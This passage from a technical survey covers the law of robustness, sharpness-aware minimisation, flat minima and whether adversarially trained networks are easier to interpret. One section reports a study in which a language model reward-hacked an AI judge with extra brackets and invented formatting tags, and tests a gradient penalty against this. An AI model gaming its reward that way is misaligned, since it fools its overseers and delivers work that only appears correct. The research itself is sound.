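Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a need for 1 to 10 million parameters, while one parameter per example would give only tens of thousands. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the right dimension.

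Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, does little to get around the law. A robust network compressed to make it easier to read would lose either some of its smoothness or some of its fit to the noisy labels.

However, the law applies only to models that memorise noise, so it doesn't require a robust model to be large if training stops before the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that nearly reaches the limit by placing a smooth bump around each training example, with a height equal to that example's label. This function takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and is little more than a lookup table. A robust network that learned only the real pattern might need far fewer parameters.

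### Later versions of the law

A parameter count is also an imperfect measure of complexity, because a network can have redundant parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a version that avoids this problem for two-layer networks with activations such as ReLU. These networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined along folds. A function with $k$ folds that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{n/k}$, up to a logarithmic factor, however many units the network has. A smooth fit therefore needs roughly as many folds as examples, again up to a logarithmic factor, so in this setting the function itself has to be complicated.

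von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They measured the average distance from an example to the decision boundary and again found that robust fitting needs about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments, they trained networks of different widths in the ordinary way until accuracy on the training data reached 99%. Wider networks had larger average distances, although the growth levelled off. These networks had no adversarial training, so the extra size seems to have helped by itself.

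The strength of the law depends on the data. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) reports that the bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) for models with weights of moderate size does not assume isoperimetry, but loses the factor $d$ and becomes about $\sqrt{n/p}$. Size alone may also not make a network robust. Peter cites work on networks with random, fixed hidden weights that remain fragile however large they are.

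Peter also proved that the original rate holds when each input depends on the one before. This is closer to an agent's situation, since what an agent sees depends on where it just was. But the theorem assumes that the process generating the inputs doesn't change, whereas an agent in training keeps changing its behaviour and therefore what it sees.

### Size and complexity in trained networks

Before any of these theorems, Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs larger networks. They started with a very small convolutional network for handwritten digits and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could classify ordinary digits well, but when trained against a strong attack they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and their loss on altered images kept falling as they grew.

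The researchers explain this with a picture of points that a straight line can separate. A robust boundary must also avoid a small square around each point, which represents all the permitted alterations. If the line cuts through some of the squares, the boundary has to bend around them. A collapse during training doesn't prove that a network is too small, because Shah and colleagues saw one in networks large enough to represent a robust solution.

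Chang and colleagues varied the complexity of CLIP models without adversarial training. In a vision transformer, they raised a scaling factor from 0.9 to 1.5, and their measure of simplicity fell from 3.31 to 2.64. Accuracy under a standard multi-step gradient attack rose from 17.3% to 32.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. When they made a smaller model simpler by smoothing its activation function, its accuracy under the same attack fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

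This pattern held for most gradient-based attacks, but not for Pixle, which rearranges pixels without using gradients. The transformer resisted Pixle best at an intermediate setting. The pattern may arise because smoother models give gradient-based attacks a more reliable direction to follow, which would strengthen the attacks without making the models much more fragile in other ways. Consistent with this, attacks built on the smoothest models were also slightly better at fooling a different model. For common corruptions such as fog and blur, moderate smoothing improved average accuracy in two of the three models, so the best level of complexity seems to depend on the disturbance.

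Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, argued that simplicity helps robustness. They adversarially trained networks of the same design to recognise one class of image, such as dogs. Some networks had only the labels "dog" and "other", while others had up to ten classes. For a fair comparison, an attack counted as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class. Networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with ten, although finer labels slightly improved accuracy in ordinary training.

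They then combined ten yes-or-no networks into one ten-class classifier. Under a length-limited attack, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 55.5% for a small convolutional network and from 61.7% to 63.6% for a larger one.

"Simple" here describes the task. A two-label network had the same architecture as a ten-label one, so it had more capacity for each distinction. This fits the finding that robustness needs larger networks. The combined classifier contains ten networks, so a person would have more to read.

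### Fewer inputs, more complicated functions

Some of these results concern how much of the input a classifier uses, while others concern how complicated a function it computes. The constructed tasks show that the two can change independently:

| Task | Best ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One strong and 100 weak features, limit per coordinate | Weighted sum of 101 inputs | One input |
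| The same features, limit on length | Weighted sum of 101 inputs | Weighted sum of 101 inputs |
| Many coordinates, each 51% reliable | Sum of all inputs | Sum of all inputs after rounding |
| Hard function with an easy clue | One input | Hard function of $n$ inputs |

On handwritten digits, robust networks seem to use fewer pixels but need more capacity. Chalasani and colleagues found that, with alterations limited to 0.3 per pixel, explanations of robust networks were concentrated on fewer pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks collapsed at the same limit. A robust network may therefore rely on less of the image but process that part in a more complicated way. It might, for example, round each pixel it uses. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so rounding could undo many alterations, but it would take extra units.

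When a network uses fewer inputs, it is easier to identify what it relies on, but it may be harder to understand how it combines those inputs. In Nakkiran's task with the hard function, the fragile classifier is the more legible one, because anyone can see that it copies the first coordinate. Someone who examined the robust classifier could learn that it uses the other $n$ bits and still not know how it combines them.

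How much the function's complexity matters depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose the mouse in the maze has to recognise cheese even when an attacker alters the pixels. Its network might use fewer pixels but need a more elaborate cheese detector. The whole computation would then take more work to trace, but someone who only wanted to know whether the mouse responds to cheese could treat the detector as a single part and ignore what is inside it.

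## Do flat minima mean fewer features?

Robustness training can also protect a network against changes to its own weights, by steering it towards flat minima and away from sharp ones, where small weight changes raise the loss a lot. This kind of training doesn't alter the data, so it doesn't directly discourage the network from relying on fragile cues. The usual argument that it produces simpler networks is based on how much information the weights contain.

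### Flatness and description length

The argument goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997). If the loss hardly changes when a weight changes, that weight doesn't need to be specified precisely. Specifying a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 means choosing among about 1,000 distinguishable values, which takes about 10 bits. If an error of 0.1 does no harm, there are only about 10 values, and 3.3 bits are enough. A flat minimum therefore has a shorter description than a sharp one.

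The bits in this argument describe weights, and a network could store a hundred features in weights that tolerate a lot of rounding. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, also distinguish simplicity bias, which concerns the features a network learns, from flatness, which concerns its weights. Connecting the two requires a proof.

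Sharpness also depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. Researchers often measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how strongly the loss curves upwards along each weight. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that this number can change while the network's function stays the same. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) explains that multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged.

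A network's minimum can become sharper while the network computes the same function from the same feature. For example, let $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$, with a single training example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and the loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Any positive weights with $aw = 1$ fit the example perfectly, and the trace of the loss's Hessian at those weights is $2(a^2 + w^2)$. The trace is 4 when $a = w = 1$ and about 200 when $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$.

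A sharp network is therefore not necessarily complicated. The objection is weaker against comparisons between the flattest settings that fit the data. In the example, 4 is the lowest value any setting can reach, so rescaling can't lower it. Much of the theory on flatness and features concerns these flattest settings.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. It has the same min-max form as adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone. Each update has four steps:

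1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights $\theta$. This is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move a fixed distance $\rho$ in that direction, to the point $\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $\tilde\theta$, on the same batch of examples.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from $\tilde\theta$.

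A steep valley with loss $50\theta^2$ and a shallow one with loss $0.5\theta^2$ both have a minimum loss of zero, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. SAM favours the shallow valley because the worst loss within $\rho = 0.1$ of the minimum is 0.005 there, compared with 0.5 in the steep one.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) shows that for small $\rho$, a SAM step is approximately an ordinary step on the loss plus a penalty, $L(\theta) + \rho\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$. The penalty is largest where the loss is most sensitive to the weights.

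### Fewer directions and silent neurons

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how many directions a layer's activations occupy. They recorded one layer's activations on the training images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. The "feature rank" is the number of these directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.

SAM lowered this rank in many kinds of network. Halfway through a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it fell from 412 to 346, and in the last block from 680 to 617. Three quarters of the way through a larger transformer, it fell from 595 to 314. The one exception was an MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, where the rank at the same depth rose from 301 to 477. On smaller image datasets, the rank kept falling as $\rho$ increased, even after $\rho$ was large enough to reduce test accuracy.

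An experiment with a small network showed one way this can happen. The researchers trained a network of 100 neurons on data generated by a network of three. SAM reduced the feature rank, here the number of directions needed to explain 99.99% of the variance, from 19 to 4. At the largest $\rho$, only 10 of the 100 neurons responded to any training example.

The penalty on the gradient explains the silent neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, every active neuron adds to the gradient, so switching a neuron off makes the gradient smaller. For a training example $x$, each SAM step includes a term that lowers the input to neuron $j$ by

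$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\|\nabla f\|}\,\sigma(\langle w_j, x\rangle)\,\|x\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $f$ is the network's output and $\sigma(\langle w_j, x\rangle)$ is the neuron's activation. The term is zero for a neuron that is already off and larger for one that responds strongly. If the network needs the neuron to fit the data, the rest of the update pushes its input back up. Otherwise, the input can drift below zero, where a ReLU neuron's output is zero. The effect is strongest early in training, when the loss is high. It differs from weight decay, which shrinks weights directly. Under SAM the weights of this network grew.

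This would help legibility, since a person might have 10 neurons to examine instead of 100. But the effect was much weaker in larger networks. In the last block of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, 77% of the neurons stayed active at the largest $\rho$, compared with 100% in ordinary training. In a vision transformer, SAM silenced no neurons, so a person would have just as many to examine. The rank still fell, mainly because the attention layers added fewer new directions.

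The researchers also checked whether SAM improves accuracy because it lowers the rank. They trained networks to match images with captions and forced the last layers to have a low rank. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of the matching task and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points, so the lower rank seems to be a side effect.

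### One feature in every neuron

Gatmiry and colleagues proved that, in one setting, the flattest network really does have the fewest possible features. Their network adds up the outputs of $m$ neurons, $\sum_j \phi(\theta_j^\top x)$, and the input must have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. The activation function $\phi$ must satisfy certain smoothness conditions, which $\phi(z) = z^3 + z$ does and ReLU does not. Among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, the flattest are those for which

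$$\theta_j^\top x_i = \phi^{-1}(y_i/m)$$

for every neuron $j$ and every example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The right side doesn't depend on $j$, so every neuron computes the same number and contributes an equal share of the label. On the training data, the whole layer contains one feature, copied $m$ times.

They also proved that gradient descent can reach this solution from any starting point when a little random noise is added to the labels at every step. Training with this noise is known to favour flat minima. In experiments with more examples than dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover, the neurons formed a few groups of near-copies.

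The theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could interpret the single feature. With so many input dimensions, one weighted sum of the inputs can fit any labels, including random ones. A network trained on random labels would also end up with one meaningless feature.

### The XOR network

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) used SAM to train a network whose neurons people can interpret. The network had one hidden layer and a simplified form of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output. They trained it on 100 examples, each with 30 coordinates that were either −1 or +1. The label was the product of the first two coordinates, so it was +1 if they were equal and −1 if they differed. This is the XOR problem with 28 irrelevant coordinates added.

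The network solved the task, and its four largest neurons were enough to compute the label. The largest had weights of 18.58 and −18.58 on the two relevant coordinates, while its weights on the other 28 had a combined length of only 0.02. It responded when the first coordinate was +1 and the second was −1. The next three responded to the other three combinations, and their weights on the irrelevant coordinates were similarly small.

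The four neurons account for only about half of the squared weight on the two relevant coordinates, so other neurons also respond to those coordinates. Across the whole layer, the weights on each relevant coordinate had a combined length of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any irrelevant one. However, Wen and colleagues proved that if the training set is sufficiently varied and a network of this type is close to the flattest possible, every neuron puts almost all of its weight on the relevant coordinates.

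This result depends on the architecture. When Wen and colleagues removed the normalisation but kept each neuron's bias (a constant added to its input), the flattest solutions included a network that memorises the training set. Each of its neurons responds to exactly one training example, and the network outputs 0 for everything else, so it fails on every new input. A network with four neurons, one for each combination of the relevant coordinates, is equally flat.

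The two networks are equally flat because, once a network fits the data perfectly, its sharpness depends only on how sensitive its output at each training example is to the weights. In both networks, one neuron responds to each example, and this sensitivity is as low as it can be. Sharpness is the same whether or not that neuron also responds to other examples. With 100 examples, the flattest network could therefore have four meaningful features or 100 features that each identify a single example.

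In experiments without the normalisation, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solutions did much worse on new inputs. With another kind of normalisation, memorising solutions were again among the flattest, but SAM found solutions that worked on new inputs. Something other than flatness must therefore have determined whether SAM's solutions generalised.

### What flatness compresses

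Chen and colleagues argue that flatness measures how compressed a network's representations are. Building on earlier work by Chao Ma and Lexing Ying, they start from the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the result changes by $W\delta$. Changing the weights by at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$ could have had the same effect. So if small changes to the weights can't alter the output much, small changes to the input can't either.

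This gives a limit on the network's average sensitivity to its inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\| \;\le\; \|W\|\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S}.$$

The left side averages, over the $n$ training examples, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. $S$ is the sharpness. The researchers also proved that flatness limits the volume a small region of inputs takes up after passing through the network.

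Training an image classifier at higher learning rates led to flatter minima and lower sensitivity. Flatness and low sensitivity were also correlated across 181 pretrained vision transformers, after correcting for the size of the weights. In some training runs, however, the volume kept shrinking after sharpness levelled off, so flatness can't be the only cause of the shrinkage.

"Compressed" here means that the network responds less strongly, not that it responds to fewer things. Chen and colleagues measured dimensionality, the number of directions in which the output varies, as $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, where each $\lambda$ is the output's variance along one direction when the input changes slightly at random. Four directions with a variance of 4 each give a dimensionality of 4. If every variance falls to 0.04, the network is far less sensitive, but the dimensionality is still 4. Flatness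 doesn't limit the dimensionality, because the dimensionality depends only on the ratios between the variances.

### How SAM can add features

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) found that SAM can make a network learn more features. It used four image datasets in which two features each predict the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, these were hair colour and gender.

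They measured how well a network had learned each feature by training a linear probe on its last layer. The probe's training images contained every combination of the two features equally often, so it couldn't use one feature to guess the other. The table gives the probe's error on new images, first for a network trained with ordinary gradient descent and then for one trained with SAM.

| Dataset | Easier feature | Harder feature |
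|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour: 10.9% → 8.7% | Gender: 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird: 11.7% → 7.8% | Background: 21.8% → 19.7% |
| Digits with photographs | Digit: 0.1% → 0.1% | Photograph: 12.7% → 10.2% |
| Digits with clothing | Digit: 5.8% → 0.3% | Clothing: 11.6% → 10.5% |

SAM made the harder feature easier to decode in every case, most clearly on CelebA. On Waterbirds and the clothing images, the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. The harder features could already be decoded to some extent after ordinary training, since the error on CelebA was below the 50% that guessing would give.

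To find out why, the researchers built a toy problem with an easy feature, whose classes a straight line can separate, and a hard one, whose classes form two intertwined spirals. Either feature alone gives the right label. The network computes the two separately and combines them as $v_{\text{easy}}\Phi_{\text{easy}}(x) + v_{\text{hard}}\Phi_{\text{hard}}(x)$. A simplified version of SAM perturbs only the weights $v_{\text{easy}}$ and $v_{\text{hard}}$.

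SAM's second step moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss most. The network relies mainly on the easy feature, so this step reduces $v_{\text{easy}}$. The third step therefore computes the gradient on a network that relies less on the easy feature than the original does. This helps the hard feature in two ways.

One is that training gives more weight to examples that the hard feature gets wrong. Gradient descent weights each example by how badly the network does on it, and for this loss the weight is $1/(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is the score for the right answer. If the easy feature contributes 4 and the hard one −1 on one example, and they contribute 1 and 2 on another, both examples have a score of 3 and, in ordinary training, a weight of 0.047. If SAM halves $v_{\text{easy}}$, the scores become 1 and 2.5, and the weights 0.27 and 0.08. The first example now counts more than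 three times as much as the second, and it is the one the network can learn something about the spiral from.

The other is a change in learning speed. The update to each feature is proportional to its weight $v$, so halving $v_{\text{easy}}$ also halves the update to the easy feature. The reduction is the same for every example in a batch.

Springer and colleagues then trained the toy network without SAM but with one or both of these effects built in. Each effect alone improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and the two together matched SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM reweights examples as expected, but they could not check the change in learning speed because a real network doesn't represent its features separately.

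### Rank is not the number of concepts

SAM can thus both lower the rank of a representation and make more features decodable. These are compatible because rank depends on how widely the activations vary, while a probe only needs a direction that cleanly separates two groups.

If hair colour moves a layer's activations by 10 in either direction along one axis and gender moves them by 0.7 along another, the variances are 100 and 0.49. Hair colour accounts for 99.5% of the total, so the feature rank at a 99% threshold is 1. A linear probe could still read gender perfectly if there is little noise along the second axis. Conversely, a network could spread hair colour over 50 directions, each responding to a slightly different cue, and have a rank of 50 with only one decodable concept. If SAM removed the redundant directions and strengthened a weak one, the rank would fall and the number of decodable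 concepts would rise.

This is only a possible explanation, since the two groups studied different networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly measured intermediate layers while Springer and colleagues probed the last one. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so better decoding doesn't prove that networks trained with SAM base their answers on more features.

The combination could help or hurt legibility. A person would have fewer directions to examine, and the concepts in them might be cleaner. But if a network fits as many concepts as before into fewer directions, the concepts may have to overlap more, which is called superposition. A single direction or neuron would then respond to several unrelated things.

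### Flat rewards and robust policies

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a flat minimum is a policy that keeps earning about the same reward when its weights change slightly. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with robustness to disturbed actions. A small change to the weights shifts the action that the policy chooses. If the reward stays the same, the agent must be able to tolerate that shift. They show that a policy with constant reward for weight changes up to size $\mathcal{E}$ can tolerate action changes up to some $\Delta^*$, with

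$$\Delta^* \le \|J\|\,\mathcal{E} + O(\mathcal{E}^2),$$

where $J$ measures how far the average action moves per unit change in the weights. Strictly, this formula sets a ceiling on the tolerance and doesn't guarantee a minimum, so the case for robustness rests mainly on the experiments.

Lee and Yoon added SAM to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained simulated robots to move forwards. They then disturbed the robots in various ways:

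| Robot and disturbance | Reward with PPO | Reward with SAM and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random noise in its actions | 4758 → 1469 | 6523 → 4949 |
| Walker2d, random noise in its actions | 4883 → 607 | 5129 → 2033 |
| Walker2d, torso 20% heavier | 4957 → 782 | 5205 → 5284 |
| Hopper, slightly less friction | 3075 → 1580 | 3500 → 2728 |

The policies trained with SAM were flatter and usually lost less reward, although on Walker2d they still lost more than half of it when their actions were noisy. In a simpler task, an agent had to reach a goal on the far side of two obstacles. The PPO agent took the shortest route, through the narrow gap between them, while the SAM agent kept a safer distance from the obstacles.

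None of this shows what happened to the features inside the policies. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining SAM with randomly switching off neurons during training lowered the rank of representations in reinforcement learning. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a link between flat minima and training that rewards an agent for varying its actions. Neither finding involves people trying to read a policy.

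### Flatness and reward hacking

Flatness may also influence which objective an agent learns. Reward hacking is when an agent exploits errors in its reward to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this in language models by penalising the squared size of the gradient, which is close to what SAM does.

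They reason that two answers with nearly the same meaning should deserve nearly the same reward, so if the measured reward jumps between them, at least one measurement must be wrong. A policy at a flat peak is less likely to depend on such a jump than a policy at a sharp one. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, but a language model's words do not.

In one experiment, a small model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Without any penalty, it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a standard penalty for straying from the original model, and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run with a smaller model, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so it might serve as a warning sign that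 doesn't require reading the model's features.

Two other papers extend the idea. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM itself to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that reward hacking in image generators fell most when training flattened the reward with respect to both the inputs and the weights.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could also favour a peak that is flat but wrong. The mouse that runs to the upper right corner of its maze may be at such a peak. It reaches the cheese every time in training, and small changes to its weights may affect its performance no more than they would for a mouse that looks for cheese. If so, the penalty would not make training more likely to produce the intended objective.

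### Are flatter models easier to read?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether people, or language models standing in for them, can describe the features of flatter networks more accurately. The XOR study comes closest, but its network was tiny and the researchers already knew which two coordinates mattered.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a related idea by forcing most of a language model's neurons to be inactive at any moment. For each of 100 neurons, another language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies that the guesses for the ordinary model were right about 61% of the time, not far above the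 50% expected by chance.

SAM might bring a similar benefit if it silenced neurons to the same degree, but it left 77% of the neurons active in the last block of the ResNet and silenced none in the vision transformer. A direct test would be to train the same language model with and without SAM to the same loss, then score descriptions of each version's neurons in this way.

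## Are adversarially trained image classifiers easier for people to understand?

Researchers have studied the legibility of adversarially trained image classifiers much more closely than that of flatter networks. Pictures generated from the internals of these classifiers are clearly easier to recognise than those from ordinary ones. But when researchers tested how well people could predict what individual parts of a network respond to, the benefit of adversarial training depended on which pictures they saw.

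### Gradients that trace objects

Researchers can see what a classifier responds to by computing the gradient of its loss with respect to the input image. The gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how much the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. Displayed as an image, the gradient highlights the pixels that affect the answer most.

Tsipras and colleagues made such images for handwritten digits and two sets of photographs. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks traced edges and other visible parts of the objects. Earlier researchers had needed sophisticated processing to get recognisable pictures from ordinary networks, but Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled and clipped the values.

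They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger alterations than they had used in training. The altered images for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for robust networks often looked like real examples of another class.

The researchers attribute the difference to training that teaches the classifiers to ignore alterations that people also ignore. They judged the pictures by eye and described the gradient experiments as "only exploratory".

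### Training on one kind of feature

Noisy gradients suggest that ordinary networks use cues people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building training sets with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features.

To build the robust set, the researchers took a photograph $x$ and computed its activations $g(x)$ in the last hidden layer of a robust network. They then altered a different, randomly chosen photograph until its activations in that layer were close to $g(x)$, and gave it the label of $x$. Any feature that the robust network didn't use should have stayed roughly as it was in the random photograph, so it could not help to predict the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and also fairly robust. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the network trained on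 the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

For the non-robust set, they might take a photograph of a dog, alter it imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". To a person, every image in this set simply has the wrong label. The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels:

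| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class that depends on the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the hardest test, because every dog there might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The networks did much better than guessing, which means that the invisible patterns help to predict the class.

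Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Cleaning up the pictures used to explain an ordinary network may hide the features it uses. An explanation with both qualities requires changing how the network is trained.

However, some non-robust features may be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, adversarial training might discard some features that a person could name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, since useful features should be enough on their own for a network to learn good representations.

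### Turning activations back into images

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined what the last hidden layer of a robust network encodes. They took two unrelated photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and altered the first until the layer's activations $R$ matched those for the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

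With an ordinary network, the result still looked almost exactly like $x_1$, even though its activations were nearly those of $x_2$. With a robust network, it looked like $x_2$, even for photographs of kinds of objects that were not in the training data.

The researchers then limited how far the first photograph could change. A small change was enough to produce a close match in the ordinary network, but the robust network required a change far larger than any attack used in training. Robust training therefore affects how a network responds to changes much larger than those it was trained on.

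The researchers also tried to visualise individual features by altering an image to maximise one activation. For ordinary networks, this tends to produce meaningless patterns unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. For robust networks, it produced recognisable patterns without any constraints. The same activation gave the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and similar patterns appeared in the test photographs that activated it most. The researchers could also add a chosen feature to a photograph by increasing the corresponding activation.

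### Why the pictures get clearer

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the two classes are clouds of points with the same shape. In an example with invented numbers, the clouds are centred at $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The classes differ mostly along the first axis, but the best ordinary classifier gives the second ten times as much weight because it has so little noise. Each weight is the centre's coordinate divided by the variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. The classifier's gradient points in the direction of these weights, about 79° away from the line between the two centres.

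Training against an attack with limited length has the same effect as replacing each variance $s$ with a larger one,

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ increases with the strength of the attack. If $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weights are now 0.84 and 0.73, and the gradient is only 35° from the line between the centres. Following it changes an example of one class into something more like the other. If the noise were equal in every direction, as in the earlier example with 101 features, this kind of training would not turn the gradient at all.

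Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, suggest that something similar happens with photographs. Natural images are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers call this part the image manifold. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something like noise. Kim and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks' decision boundaries tilt towards directions in which natural images hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

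One experiment tested part of this idea with a generative network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The difference between an image and its reconstruction served as a rough measure of the image's distance from the manifold. On three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. These adversarial examples are made by following the gradient, so the gradients of robust networks must point more nearly along the manifold.

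Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, showed that for very small input changes, a model is robust to changes that leave the manifold if and only if its gradient lies along the manifold. A small change $u$ to the input changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, so if changes that leave the manifold have little effect, the gradient must have almost no component in those directions.

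Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so sensitivity in other directions is easier to give up. The researchers describe this as an argument supported by experiments, not a proof.

They also distinguished the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, which carries none. When a network has to tell cats from dogs, the animal is the signal and the background may be a distractor. They proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier involves only the signal. To test real networks, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

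However, robust training on CIFAR-10 produced the most natural gradients at an intermediate strength. As the researchers strengthened the training, networks first became less sensitive to changes off the manifold. Beyond some point they also became less sensitive to changes along it, and their accuracy fell sharply. Another neural network, rather than people, judged how natural the gradients were by their similarity to an image generator's gradients.

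### Sharp pictures and faithful ones

A clear picture may not accurately describe the network that produced it. Kim and colleagues give the example of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp pictures mainly by recovering parts of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. They therefore tested whether the gradients of robust networks identify pixels that matter to the network's decision.

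Researchers ranked the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image by gradient, replaced the top 10% to 90% with a constant value, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels were important, accuracy should fall more than it does after random removal. In a second test, they removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should reduce accuracy less than random removal.

Training against stronger attacks improved scores on both tests, except that the plain gradient did not improve on the second test for networks trained against length-limited attacks. The networks with better gradients were also mostly less accurate on ordinary images.

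These tests show that the highlighted pixels contain information about the label, but not necessarily that the original network used them. A gradient that always outlined the object might score well even if the original network had relied on the background, because the newly trained network could learn to predict the label from the object.

### From texture to shape

Adversarial training also changes which visible features a network uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) compared networks with 97 human observers on images whose shape and texture conflicted, and found that people relied more on shape than the networks did. When one image combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network's top answer was "Indian elephant".

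Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training reduces this preference for texture. They redrew test photographs in various artistic styles, which destroyed most of the texture but kept the outlines. They scored each network only on redrawn photographs whose originals it had classified correctly.

| Network | Caltech-256: original → redrawn | Tiny ImageNet: original → redrawn |
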